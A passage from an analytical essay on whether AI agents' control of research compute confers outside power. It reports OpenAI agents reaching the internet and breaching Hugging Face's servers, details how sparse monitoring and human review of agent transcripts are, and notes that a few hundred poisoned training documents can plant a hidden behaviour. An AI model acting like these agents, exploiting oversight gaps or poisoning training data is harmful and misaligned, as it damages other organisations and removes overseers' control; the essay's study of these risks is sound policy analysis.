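In the July case, OpenAI had warnings but did not understand them. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, about eight weeks before the company began its main response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on its own systems and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its agents. Hugging Face had also replaced some of the stolen credentials by the time OpenAI contacted it about them.

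OpenAI calculated afterwards that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

OpenAI reacted much faster in September. Pistillo and colleagues quote its account of a case in which the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. In August OpenAI had said that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. It may not have classed the September alert as that severe, but stopping the run took five times as long as the 30-minute limit.

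Nearly three hours is long enough for an agent to copy data or send messages to other agents, but short for affecting an election or retraining a model. During the July attack, agents moved from one Hugging Face server to several groups of servers from one day to the next.

People see almost none of what the agents do. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and staff review about 50 of those. That implies a total of 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most one in a million. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000.

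Those shares don't measure how often misuse goes unnoticed. If the monitors reliably flag the worst cases, a few people can review them. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue against making a person approve every action, because that person tends to start approving actions without scrutiny, or the company loses business to a competitor with fewer checks.

The important figure is how many harmful actions get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies plant deliberate flaws in agents' work and count how many go undetected. Airport security in the United States already runs a similar test by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind for the people who review AI agents.

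Human review could also fail in an emergency. At 50 transcripts a week, staff would need 100 weeks to read 5,000 flagged transcripts from one incident. In a crisis they would presumably stop the agents first and read the transcripts later, or work faster, but nobody outside the companies knows how much faster.

### What governments can order

The sceptic is right that governments have power over an AI developer through law and its physical assets. A data centre is a large building with an enormous electricity supply, so a determined government could shut one down. Governments also control contracts, licences and courts. The Department of Defense could stop buying from Anthropic in February 2026, and Anthropic's chips gave the company no way to prevent that.

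Officials might not know when to act. According to 80,000 Hours, transparency laws in California, New York and the EU cover models only once companies start selling them. California is a partial exception, because SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But officials would learn little from a summary about how much compute agents control or what the agents are doing with it on a given day.

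The EU has the strongest formal powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They apply mainly to models on the European market, and the act largely exempts research and development before release. The Commission could therefore remove a product from the market more easily than it could stop the experiment that led to it.

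Two U.S. bills described by Pistillo and colleagues would go further. The FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers to the secretary of commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give them to the secretary of homeland security. Neither is law. Congress has so far used its power to ask questions. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president discussed the Hugging Face case at a 30 September hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks".

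The hearing is evidence against the claim that research compute has no political effect. Agents running on one company's research chips attacked another company, and within three months senators were discussing how to respond. But this did not give political power to anyone who used the compute. The agents had not sought the hearing, and if it leads to stricter rules, both they and OpenAI will have less freedom.

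### Consent and slow adoption

Power over people also depends on their cooperation, which someone might win by persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading people to act against their own interests. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model outdid professional canvassers, which is some evidence against this prediction. But participants were only asked to give up part of a £1 bonus, which is a much smaller sacrifice than an official would make by risking her career.

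The argument that AI is adopted slowly applies better to hospitals or courts than to AI developers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, although it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. By contrast, Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code it merged by November 2026. An AI developer understands the technology, can test most code automatically and needs no regulator's permission to change how its staff work. The adoption delays that protect the rest of society are therefore shortest at the companies that have the research compute.

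Control of research compute matters less if everything AI agents produce with it still has to pass through slow institutions before it has effects outside the company. A new medicine needs trials no matter who designed it. But a new version of ChatGPT reaches users as soon as OpenAI puts it on its servers, because they already have the app.

### When institutions need people less

The sceptic assumes that governments, courts and markets will go on responding to people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues question this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people control such institutions partly through deliberate acts, such as voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions can't function without human work. A government that needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army has to keep enough of them willing to do so.

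AI could weaken both kinds of control without any agent trying to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues start with the economy. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does more of the work, people earn less and have less say over what companies produce. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to give its citizens a voice. Companies that gain from these changes can spend some of their profits to influence politics and culture, which makes the changes harder to reverse.

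Suppose workers' share of income fell from 60% to 30%. A tax on wages at the same rate would raise half as much from an economy of the same size, and the government would have to find the rest elsewhere. If much of it came from a few AI developers, officials would still have the legal power to close one of their data centres, but they would think carefully before doing so because it would cost the government more revenue.

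Narayanan and Kapoor would probably answer that badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They point to Waymo, a self-driving car company with a strong reputation for safety, which overtook Cruise after Cruise lost its licence. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect competition to discourage human oversight, because a firm that insists on it will be slower than its rivals.

Anthropic's own work suggests how strong that pressure could be. Pistillo and colleagues quote the company as saying that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. Removing all that waiting would make the average session up to five times as fast. A company would give up that speed only if mistakes, customers or regulators made working faster worse for it than waiting.

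Both arguments could be right about different industries. When a car hits someone, the police and newspapers investigate, so its maker soon faces consequences for the mistake. If an AI system gives a ministry slightly worse advice than an official would have, nobody may ever find out. Human control is therefore more likely to weaken in work whose quality is hard to judge, which includes much of government.

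*Gradual Disempowerment* presents a theory about the future, and workers' share of American income has stayed close to 60% for more than a century. The theory is also about the use of AI throughout society, which depends mostly on inference. Research compute contributes by making the models better and cheaper. If the theory is right, most of the influence would go to the companies that sell the systems, or to the systems that officials come to rely on, so the person or agent who ran the experiments would gain no particular advantage.

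### Where the premises hold

| Premise | AI agent | Human insider | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can withdraw the compute | Yes, and OpenAI did so within days | Yes, but she keeps her knowledge and contacts | Only its chip suppliers or a government |
| Someone will notice misuse in time | Probably, if the misuse is large | Less certain, if she has authority over the systems involved | Often only if the company reports it |
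| Outside power requires law, consent and assets | Yes, and the agent has no legal standing or property | Yes, and she has some of each | Yes, and the company already has all of them |

The argument is strongest for an AI agent acting alone, which could lose its chips at any time and would need people or companies for almost anything that requires a signature. An insider can sign contracts, but some companies limit what she can do alone. As of May, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to a model's parameters, according to 80,000 Hours. A chief executive who could change that rule would be harder to stop.

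The argument mostly fails for the company. Research compute adds to the money, products and contracts through which the company already deals with governments and customers. Competition or political opposition may leave it with much less influence than it hopes for, but nobody is likely to take its chips away on short notice.

Even for an agent, the conclusion does not quite follow from the premises. They show that an agent can't keep the compute or use it to command anyone outside the company, but it might still use the compute briefly to change something that other people go on using. The sceptic would have to add that nothing an agent does before it loses the chips can matter much afterwards. That is doubtful, because adding 250 documents to a training set can give a model a hidden behaviour, and the company may then run that model for years.
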